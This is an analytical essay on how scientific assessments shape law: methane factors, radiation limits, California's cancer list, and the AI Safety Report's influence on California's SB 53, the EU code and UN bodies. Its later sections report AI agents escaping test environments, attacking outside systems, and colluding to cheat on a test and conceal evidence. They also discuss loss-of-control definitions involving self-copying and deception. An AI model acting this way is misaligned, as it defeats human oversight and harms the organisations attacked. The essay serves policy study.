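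Suppose a country has a million dairy cows, and each releases an average of 100 kilograms of methane a year. Its statisticians multiply the two figures to get 100,000 tonnes. If they have no measurements of methane per cow, they can use a default figure from the IPCC's guidelines. They then multiply the total by 28 to convert it to its carbon dioxide equivalent, 2.8 million tonnes. If power stations, cars and factories emit another 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country reports a total of 7.8 million tonnes.

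This method became common in stages, according to UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, a history by the climate convention's secretariat. In 1995 the convention's members decided that countries "may" use the IPCC's 100-year factors in their reports. The Kyoto Protocol made the factors more important because its targets covered six gases together, so a country that cut methane needed an agreed rate for counting the cut toward its target. In 2002 governments decided that countries reporting a combined total "should" use the same factors. A 2013 UNFCCC decision required industrial countries to use a newer set starting in 2015. In 2022 governments required every member to use the factors from the IPCC's 2013 report by the end of 2024.

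| IPCC report | Period | Methane factor | The herd's emissions, in tonnes of carbon dioxide | Use in treaty reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 years | 21 | 2.1 million | First Kyoto targets |
| 2007 | 100 years | 25 | 2.5 million | Industrial countries from 2015 |
| 2013 | 100 years | 28 | 2.8 million | All members by the end of 2024 |
| 2013 | 20 years | 84 | 8.4 million | Extra information only |

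Methane from the same cows counts for a third more in the third row than in the first because scientists revised the factor and governments adopted the change. A revision doesn't affect countries' reports until governments adopt it. In 2021 the IPCC lowered its estimate for methane from livestock to about 27, but countries still use 28 in their reports, and governments have until 2028 to consider an update. They also chose not to use the IPCC's separate, slightly higher factor for methane from fossil fuels.

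A treaty covering several gases would have needed a rate for converting between them even without the IPCC. The IPCC probably influenced which rate governments chose.

### One radiation limit, from evidence to law

In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a private organisation of specialists, recommended that people who work with radiation receive a radiation dose of no more than 50 millisieverts a year. Most people receive two or three millisieverts a year from natural sources.

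During the 1980s, new research on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suggested that radiation causes more cancer than scientists had thought. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviewed this research in its 1986 and 1988 reports. The UN General Assembly had set up the committee in 1955 to assess the levels and effects of radiation, according to *UNSCEAR*, a page by the International Radiation Protection Association. Like the UN panel on AI, the committee does not set rules.

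The ICRP drew on UNSCEAR's reports and an American review. In June 1990 it announced that radiation was three times as harmful as it had estimated in 1977, and that it would recommend cutting the limit for workers by 60% (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Keeping the risk at the level it had accepted in 1977 would have required a limit of about 17 millisieverts a year, a third of the old one. The ICRP settled on an average of 20 a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. UNSCEAR did not have to judge how much risk a nuclear worker should accept, because the ICRP made that judgment.

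The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards with its member states' authorisation, and it takes both UNSCEAR's findings and the ICRP's recommendations into account. It included the new limit in its standards in 1996, and the European Union put the limit in a directive the same year. Britain, then an EU member, was legally required to implement the directive, and its regulations with a limit of 20 millisieverts a year took effect in 2000.

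According to the ICRP, the law in most countries follows its recommendations closely. The United States is a major exception and still allows workers to receive 50 millisieverts a year. American officials knew about the new evidence but also considered the cost. In 2009 the American delegation to a committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) asked how much implementing the 1990 recommendations had cost.

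The United States did adopt another of the ICRP's principles, that employers should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the limit. The principle depends on the assumption that every dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both, on the grounds that they "lack sound scientific basis" (quoted by the American Institute of Physics, AIP). He also wants to quadruple nuclear energy production, according to Fortune (2026).

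On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed dropping the principle but keeping the existing dose limits. AIP reported that the draft also keeps the assumption about small doses. The president's order therefore put one part of the international system at risk in the United States, but the numerical limit and the underlying science were harder to remove.

### A cancer list that updates itself

California ties its cancer warnings almost automatically to the findings of an international body. In 1986 its voters approved Proposition 65, under which the state publishes a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer" and businesses must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical. *How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list*, from the state office that administers the law (OEHHA), describes four routes to the list. One requires the state to list chemicals that the International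 Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has identified as causing cancer in people or laboratory animals.

IARC, part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer: carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic, or not classifiable. IARC (2019) makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation, which it leaves to governments. But under the California Code of Regulations' *Chemical Listings by Reference to California Labor Code Section 6382(b)(1)*, every substance IARC classifies as carcinogenic goes on the state's list. Substances in the "probable" and "possible" groups are also listed if there is sufficient evidence from animals. The condition for the "possible" group reflects a court ruling, *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard*, that being in that group may not be enough on its own.

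Seventeen scientists at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, as probably carcinogenic in 2015. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment announced that it would list the chemical under Proposition 65. The office received 9,183 comments, according to *Glyphosate to be Listed under Proposition 65*, but it could not consider objections to IARC's science. The listing took effect in July 2017.

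This case is unusually good evidence of influence. The same office had assessed glyphosate in 1997 and 2007 and found no evidence either time that it causes cancer, according to the facts set out in the California Court of Appeal's *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018). The court took those facts from Monsanto's complaint, but the office's own explanation of the listing is also based on IARC's classification. Without that classification, California would very probably have left glyphosate off the list.

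Monsanto, which made Roundup, argued that a foreign body unaccountable to Californians should not decide what goes on the list. The court disagreed, reasoning that voters had made the policy decision in 1986, when they chose to warn people about carcinogens, and that IARC only supplied facts for carrying it out. The court also cited the safeguard that a business does not have to give a warning if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. The state defines this as no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed throughout their lives. For glyphosate, the limit is 1,100 micrograms a day, according to OEHHA's *Glyphosate*.

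Glyphosate is still on California's list, but the listing lost most of its practical effect when a federal court stopped the state from enforcing the warning. In the Ninth Circuit's *NAWG, et al v. Rob Bonta, et al* (2023), two of three judges held that forcing companies to print the warning violated their right to free speech because no scientific consensus supported it. The dissenting judge wanted a lower court to examine the state's newest wording, which she considered adequate.

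### Speed, accountability and political attack

The three links differ in how quickly a finding takes effect and in who can stop it.

| | Treaty reporting | Safety standards | Automatic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Methane factor | Dose limit for workers | Proposition 65 |
| Who adopts a new finding | Treaty members together | Expert bodies, then each country | Nobody, unless the law changes |
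| Time taken | 11 years, from the 2013 report to use by all members | About 10 years, from the 1990 announcement to British law | About 2 years for glyphosate, despite a lawsuit |
| Who is accountable | Governments that agree the reporting rules | National ministers and regulators | Voters and legislators who chose the source |
| How opponents can resist | Block an update or leave the treaty | Keep the old rule or drop part of the new one | Sue, or change the law |

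The automatic link is the fastest because officials do not have to decide again whether to accept the science. For the same reason, an opponent who has lost the scientific argument, or never had a chance to make it, can only attack the law or the scientific body, and Monsanto attacked both. American workplace regulators had already ended such a link more easily in 2012, when they stopped treating IARC's classifications as a mandatory basis for labelling chemicals as carcinogens, according to OEHHA.

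Treaty reporting is slow because so many governments have to agree, but that requirement also prevents a single government from changing the methane factor for everyone else. A government can leave the convention, as the United States is doing, and then it no longer has to report under the convention's rules. A single country can depart from the radiation standards more easily, but other countries' standards stay in place. American workers have had a higher radiation limit than British workers for a quarter of a century, and Britain has not raised its limit in response.

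All three cases involve a number or a category that a rule can refer to. A legislator can write "28" or "Group 1" into a law much more easily than a chapter explaining that the evidence is mixed. Common definitions and tests could give lawmakers similar terms for AI. But voters, treaty negotiators and safety agencies each had a problem that the scientists' work helped to solve, so these cases cannot show that people will want to use a number just because it is usable.

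### The choices behind a common measure

A measure that has become part of a rule can look purely scientific even though it contains choices that people could reasonably have made differently. IARC, for example, chose to study hazards instead of risks. A hazard is something that can cause cancer, while a risk is the probability that it will do so at a given exposure. IARC puts processed meat and tobacco smoke in the same top group because there is strong evidence that both can cause cancer. But the Global Burden of Disease project attributes an estimated 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat, and about a million to tobacco.

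The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Monsanto in the California case, argues that IARC's approach systematically overstates the danger and distorts regulation and lawsuits. IARC's defence is that even a low-risk hazard may affect many people if exposure is widespread, and that nobody knows the exposure of many populations. This is a good reason to identify hazards first, but a government still has to estimate the risk before deciding what to do, as California does when it sets an exposure level below which businesses need not give a warning.

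An institution that adopts a scientific finding can make it sound more certain than the scientists did, and this caused some of the trouble in California. IARC had called glyphosate "probably" carcinogenic, but the law placed it on a list of chemicals "known" to cause cancer. The federal judges objected to the word "known" and said the hazard was not known to more than "a small subset of the scientific community", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*.

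In methane accounting, the disputed choice is the 100-year period. When the IPCC presented the conversion method in 1990, it stressed that there was no universally accepted way to combine the relevant factors, and described its own approach as a simple one that illustrated the difficulties. In the example country, cows produce 36% of emissions with the 100-year factor and 63% with the 20-year factor, so the choice of period could affect whether a minister starts with power stations or farms. New York State chose the 20-year period for its 2019 climate law.

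Some farmers and scientists make the opposite objection. Methane breaks down after about 12 years on average, so a herd of constant size adds little further warming, while a power station with constant emissions keeps adding carbon dioxide that can last for centuries. They prefer a method that counts changes in methane emissions. But this would favour countries that already have large herds, because it would treat their existing emissions as normal and assign high emissions to a poorer country that is building up a herd.

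Climate Analytics' *Greenhouse gas accounting metrics under the Paris Agreement* argues that the present method balances short-term and long-term effects and is fully consistent with the agreement's temperature goal. Governments acknowledged in 2011 that the factors "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind", according to the UNFCCC. They have since updated the factors twice but kept the 100-year period. Changing that period would be much harder, because countries have set their targets in the current unit and a new one would make some of them, especially those with many cattle, look like much larger polluters than their present reports suggest.

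## What the Safety Report has left in laws, guidance and testing

The Safety Report defines terms and sorts risks into categories that a legislator could copy, though it contains no single number like the methane factor. California is a good place to look for such copying because many of the largest AI companies are based there, it passed the first American state law on frontier models, and its legislative staff cite their sources in footnotes.

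Officials can mention a report, use it to support a claim, or take a definition or a legal duty from it. A legal duty taken from the report would be the best evidence of influence, because it would require companies to do something they might not otherwise do.

### From the Safety Report to a California law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their models. He then asked three scholars to lead a report on how California should regulate frontier AI. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

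In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that they "build directly upon" the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report. They used it for most of their summary of what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. They quoted its definition of artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks, and adopted its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They also followed it in separating harms with clear evidence, such as scams, from those with growing but uncertain evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks.

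The most important idea they borrowed was the evidence dilemma. Bommasani and his colleagues quoted the Safety Report's description of it and argued that, because the evidence has gaps, the state should consider rules that produce more evidence. They proposed public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The Safety Report had not recommended any of these measures. The California experts added policy advice to its account of the problem, much as Britain's Committee on Climate Change did with the IPCC's findings.

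State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was by then working on a smaller bill, SB 53. At first it covered little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In March 2025 he said that a draft of the expert report might influence the bill, according to CalMatters. In July, weeks after the final version of the report appeared, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

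The committee's staff also cited the Safety Report directly in at least eight footnotes, for the definition of artificial general intelligence, a forecast of how much computation future models would use, the evidence dilemma, and evidence that some AI systems show rudimentary abilities to evade human oversight. These citations explain or support claims, and none is the source of a duty. They probably changed few votes, since the committee had already passed an earlier version of the bill by 10 to 0.

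The findings and definitions in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) credit the California experts and do not name the Safety Report. But in one finding the legislature warns of "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The California experts had listed "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" when they summarised the Safety Report, whose own summary has nearly the same list. The three dangers appear in the same order and in almost the same words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A search for the Safety Report's name would miss this link. However, the phrase appears only in a finding, which explains why the legislature acted and does not require companies to do anything.

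### Where the duties came from

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

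The computation threshold did not come from the Safety Report. President Biden had used the same number in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and Wiener had used it in SB 1047. SB 53 also took the voluntary practice of publishing a framework and made it a legal duty for all large developers. The legislators wrote in their findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, eight months before the interim edition of the Safety Report.

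Political bargaining also affected the duties. According to the Assembly committee, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. The California experts had favoured outside assessment and ample evidence on incidents. Legislators accepted the general argument for transparency but dropped or narrowed several of the measures that would have cost developers most.

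Jonathan Mehta Stein and David Evan Harris think the expert report itself weakened regulation. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025), they complain that it gave no substantive attention to whether injured people should be able to sue AI companies, and came out more than halfway through the legislative year. They expected it to delay a liability law until at least 2026. Harris knew the project well because he had reviewed the draft. But Newsom had vetoed a bill with liability rules before he commissioned the report, so the report probably gave him a better justification for the delay rather than causing it.

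### What changed after the AI break-ins

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some he had rejected two years earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm and notes that he was a likely presidential candidate.

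The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, proposes letting the state halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Developers could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect first. The report also proposes licensing independent evaluators and cutting the usual deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). None of this was law in early December, when legislators were due to return to Sacramento.

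The recommendations and the Safety Report share an adviser. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists four outside advisers, including Alondra Nelson, who was also a senior adviser to the Safety Report's 2026 edition, and Gillian Hadfield, who had reviewed the draft of the 2025 California report.

The timing suggests that the break-ins mattered more. Bengio's group had warned in February that dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release, but Newsom issued his order only in September, after the attacks. The kill switch and the outside audits were already in SB 1047, which Wiener introduced before the interim edition came out. This closely fits Kingdon's theory, since the proposal was ready in 2024 and the policy window opened in 2026. The Safety Report may have helped officials understand the attacks, but they had other experts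 to ask and an obvious reason to act.

### What "loss of control" means in four texts

The term "loss of control" is useful to compare across countries because it has no everyday legal meaning. Four texts from 2024 and 2025 show how far officials and experts agreed on it.

The January 2025 edition of the Safety Report describes situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee first issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries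 to take control from people. SB 53 includes loss of control in both the risks that developers must assess and the incidents they must report.

| Text | What counts as loss of control | Does someone have to be hurt? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Nobody controls the system, and there is no clear way to regain control | No | None |
| EU code | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | No | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law |
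| SB 53, risk assessment | The model evades its developer's or user's control | Not yet, but it must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property | Binding |
| SB 53, incident report | Loss of control of the model | Yes, death or bodily injury | Binding |
| China's framework | AI gains resources and power and competes with people for control | No | Guidance |

The texts overlap most in the behaviour they associate with the danger. The Safety Report, the EU code and the Chinese framework all discuss AI that can copy itself. The Safety Report and the EU code both include deception, and SB 53 separately requires developers to report some cases where a model deceives them to get around their controls. The texts differ most in how bad a situation has to be before the term applies.

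Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment, copies itself to a rented server and runs there for two days before engineers shut it down. Nobody is hurt. Under the Safety Report's definition, this is probably not a loss of control, because the engineers had a way to regain control. Under the EU code, it is strong evidence of the risk, since they could not reliably shut the agent down. The code also classes a model copying itself out of the developer's systems as a serious security breach, which developers should report within five days. In California the developer would not have to report the escape as a loss of control, though it might have to if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The agent's behaviour resembles the description in the Chinese framework, which does not create a duty to report it.

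California also changed the wording, adopting the Safety Report's term without its definition. Bommasani and colleagues summarised the danger as models operating "in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer", which left out the Safety Report's condition that control be hard to regain. The Assembly committee then used their wording almost exactly, although its footnote cites the Safety Report. Legislators added a requirement of death or injury for incident reports, and Newsom's agencies were trying to remove that requirement a year later.

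The UN panel's September 2026 definition describes people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or shutting down a system. This is closer to the EU code's definition than to the Safety Report's. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code and co-chairs the UN panel, which may partly explain the similarity.

### Could one document satisfy two regimes?

A developer could use one framework for most of what California and the EU code require, as long as it followed the stricter of the two on each point. Both expect the developer to explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft, who inside the company is responsible, and when it will update the document.

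A framework would still need some additions to meet both the EU code and California's SB 53. Developers following the EU code must assess harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to change people's behaviour on a large scale, which is not one of the three types of catastrophic risk in SB 53. California requires developers to publish their frameworks and explain any redactions, while the EU code requires them to give the framework to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary if necessary. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Incident reports would have to stay separate because the definitions and deadlines differ.

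China's framework does not require a comparable document from the company. The company could show Chinese officials the same text, but other rules determine whether it may offer a service in China.

The similarity between the Californian and European documents makes the two regimes more interoperable, but it is poor evidence of the Safety Report's influence, because both regimes adapted documents that companies were already writing. SB 53 could give international work more effect in future, because it requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body adopted a shared test for loss of control, California would require companies to describe their approach to it without needing a new state law.

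### Laws that came earlier or copied each other

Some laws came too early to have borrowed from the first full edition. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, about a month before that edition appeared. European negotiators agreed on the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, before even the interim version appeared. One of the act's recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so legislators took this wording from a political declaration rather than the Safety Report. The EU code came later and could have drawn on the report, but its drafters were filling in details of a risk that the act already covered.

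American states have also learned from each other. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, a few days before the final California report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as mirroring the New York measure. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, she had it rewritten to follow SB 53 more closely. It takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. CalMatters describes an Illinois law, SB 315, as similar too. Governor Gavin Newsom's office claimed in a May 2026 release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, that other states have "replicated and modeled" SB 53.

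Similar laws in three states should not count as three separate cases of influence. New York's legislators could have copied a phrase from the Safety Report out of California's law without reading the report. They might have done so only to let companies comply with both states' laws at once.

Other official uses, such as the ministers' forewords to the 2026 edition, are closer to publicity. In his foreword, India's Ashwini Vaishnaw praised three practices that Bengio and colleagues describe: tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. His praise would become evidence of the report's influence if Indian officials later wrote these practices into a rule, though the officials could still have learned about them from the companies that already used them.

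### Shared research priorities and joint tests

The Safety Report has also affected what researchers plan to study. In April 2025 more than a hundred people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which explicitly builds on the Safety Report. It sorts research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies topics on which rivals have reason to cooperate. For example, an American and a Chinese company may both benefit from a better way to check that an agent has shut down, even if neither wants to share its newest model.

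This is a clearer use of the Safety Report than most of those in legislation, because the document starts from the Report's survey of the evidence and sets out what researchers should do next. But Bengio was one of its lead authors, so it is not independent of his work on the Report. It also does not commit any government to fund the research. A research agency that changed its grants to match the three areas would be better evidence of an effect on policy.

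National AI safety institutes have tried to make their tests comparable. In November 2024 a group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One Meta model's academic knowledge, skill in several languages and tendency to invent facts | A pilot for later joint work |
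| February 2025 | Two models' responses to harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm |
| July 2025 | Whether agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or carried out cyberattacks | Mainly problems in the test methods |

The second exercise shows why agreement is difficult. Participants from eight countries and the European Union used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and had both people and an AI model judge the answers, and the two sometimes disagreed. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for the human judges.

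Suppose one institute finds that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in Japanese, and another finds that it refuses 75% in Kiswahili. The model's safeguards may be weaker in Kiswahili, but the translators may also have made the requests more direct, or the second group of judges may have been stricter. The institutes would need to test the same answers with the same instructions before they could tell these explanations apart.

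The exercises were mainly attempts to find out what prevents national institutes from getting the same results when they test the same system, and they do not show that the institutes can do so. The work was useful, but it probably did not depend on the Safety Report, because governments had agreed in May 2024 to form the network and the institutes had their own reasons to compare methods.

### Would officials have written the same texts anyway?

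Texts can also be similar because the same people advise several governments. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer were the lead writers of the 2025 California report and then helped write the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio reviewed the California draft. Anka Reuel, who also helped write the California report, vice-chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code. The chair of her group, Marietje Schaake, was also a senior adviser to the Safety Report. These people could have carried the same ideas to Sacramento and Brussels without a shared report.

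Even then, scientific advice could still have had influence. In Haas's theory, networks of experts matter more than the documents they write. But we could credit the Safety Report with the network's influence only if we knew that working on it had brought the experts together or changed their advice. Many of them were already prominent in a fairly small field.

Exact wording helps to distinguish the Safety Report's influence from that of its authors. An adviser might independently recommend incident reporting, but is unlikely to reproduce the report's definition of artificial general intelligence or its description of the evidence dilemma from memory. The table checks the main cases for matching wording.

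| Use | Would it probably exist without the Safety Report? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and risk categories in the California documents | Not in this form | The writers quote or closely summarise it |
| The list of dangers in SB 53's findings | Not in these words | The phrase can be traced through the California report |
| The argument that gaps in evidence justify disclosure | Yes, but perhaps less prominently | Bommasani and others also made it elsewhere |
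| The duty to publish a framework | Yes | Companies already published them |
| The 10²⁶ threshold | Yes | Biden's order and SB 1047 came first |
| The EU's attention to loss of control | Yes | The AI Act already covered it |
| The Singapore Consensus | Yes, but probably with a different structure | Many of the researchers were already working on these problems |

The strongest remaining cases of influence therefore involve language and reasoning. On the scale of five levels of influence, the Safety Report helped California's experts and legislative staff adopt terms, but there is little sign that it caused a rule or changed a company's conduct.

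The Safety Report may also have saved the California experts time, though nobody has measured this. They published their draft in March 2025, less than two months after the report's first full edition. They could rely on its survey of the science, written by 96 experts, and spend more effort on policy. Without it, they would probably have reached similar recommendations, but they might have taken longer, and Wiener had to finish his bill by September.

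SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to advise legislators on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These reviews could draw on later editions of the Safety Report. If the department recommended replacing the computation threshold because of a finding in the report, and legislators agreed, the report would for the first time have helped decide which companies the law covers.

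## How governments behaved toward the AI reports, 2023 to 2026

California's legislators borrowed the Safety Report's language in 2025, but the governor ordered stronger rules only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. National governments behaved similarly. For more than two years they commissioned and praised reports on AI safety while their summits shifted their focus toward economic growth. Then, within nine days in September 2026, about 22 countries proposed exploring an international body for AI, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the subject, and six American companies signed an accord at the White House.

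The order of events cannot prove what caused these decisions, but it can rule out some causes. For example, a report cannot have influenced a text that governments finished before reading the report.

### What the summits did with the Safety Report

Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. They commissioned the Safety Report at the first, and a new version came out shortly before each later summit.

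| Summit | Latest version of the report | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | None | Support for an independent report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim version, four days old | A network of safety institutes and promises by 16 companies to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full edition, 12 days old | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Second full edition, about two weeks old | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI |

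The Seoul results fit the Safety Report's subject best, but diplomats and companies must have negotiated most of them before the interim version appeared.

The French hosts called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement whose priorities included jobs, energy use and wider access to AI. On safety, they mainly acknowledged the earlier summits and the voluntary promises companies had made there. They did not agree on any new tests or limits for the most capable models, the subject on which the Safety Report could have helped them most.

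The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. One of Britain's objections was that the statement did not deal adequately with national security. Britain helped to run the Safety Report's secretariat, so its refusal to sign was not a rejection of the report.

A year later, the report's press office announced that the second edition's findings would inform discussions at India's AI Impact Summit (International AI Safety Report (2026)). They informed at least one, an hour-long session with Bengio, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute (dig.watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)). Asked what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to AI agents that can work for long periods, use login credentials and the internet, and interact with each other, which leaves people with less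 oversight. Five months later, agents at OpenAI did all of these things during the attack on Hugging Face.

The Delhi declaration was mostly about access to AI, skills and economic growth, and created no duties for companies that build such agents. The report came out only two weeks earlier, too late to renegotiate the declaration, but that is only part of the explanation, because the governments' nominees had read drafts months before. If the findings had changed those governments' priorities, some of the change should have shown in Delhi.

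### Why the United States withdrew its support

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, which was named in the 2025 edition, did not answer a journalist's question about the decision. In 2008 the United States had listed the sentences it disputed in the farming assessment. This time it gave no such list, so Bengio's group could not know which finding, if any, had led it not to sign.

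The United States probably objected more to international governance than to the findings. President Trump had ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and many other international bodies the month before the Safety Report came out. About ten days after its release, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet written anything, so the objection must have been to the body itself. A week later, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in Delhi, said his government rejected global governance of AI. Yet the United States joined the Delhi declaration, which suggests it was willing to sign international texts on AI if they placed little emphasis on safety or oversight.

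The refusal had few practical consequences for the report, and American companies and researchers continued to contribute. But most of the companies the findings concern are American, and their government was now less likely to press them to act on those findings.

China kept its place on the advisory panel and voted for the UN panel's members. Its state news agency, Xinhua, later relayed the UN panel's warnings without objection in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This support requires little of China. It is also building its own organisation, the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. China may take part in scientific reports partly to influence later rules, or to look more cooperative than the United States. A seat on an advisory panel is therefore weak evidence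 that a government accepts the findings.

### From the UN panel's appointment to Geneva

When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February, António Guterres stressed its value to countries with few experts of their own. He said it would let all states take part "on an equal footing", Desmarais reported. The Assembly met on 19 June to hear about the panel's work, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

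All 193 member states received the preliminary report before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, said the world "can no longer say we did not know". A clear warning has a modest influence, because a minister who has received one may find it harder to defend doing nothing after an accident.

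The panel also urged governments to cooperate more closely and invest in technical expertise, because many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems themselves. Existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The advice to invest in expertise goes slightly beyond describing the evidence, though it is hardly controversial.

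Delegations in Geneva had only five days to read the report, enough time to mention it in a speech but not to change a national position. Governments were also discussing AI in several other places that summer. Brookings mentions a G7 summit in Évian, where AI executives joined the leaders, and China's preparations for a large AI conference in Shanghai.

UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide by a UN information office, uses the Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma" for a similar finding by the UN panel. But the term has not spread far, since Bengio leads both the report and the panel, and UN press officers do not make national policy.

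The Geneva dialogue closed on 7 July. Four days later, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### Did the September brief stay non-prescriptive?

The UN panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September. It released an unedited version so that world leaders gathering in New York would have it in time, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, the panel was trying to use a policy window before it closed.

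About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*. The UN panel concluded that the agents had worked together to cheat on a test and hide the evidence, a goal that OpenAI had not given them. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's explanation of why this is worse than an ordinary error. Developers can often fix wrong answers caused by a lack of knowledge by making an AI system more competent, but greater competence can make a system more dangerous if it pursues the wrong goal.

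The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

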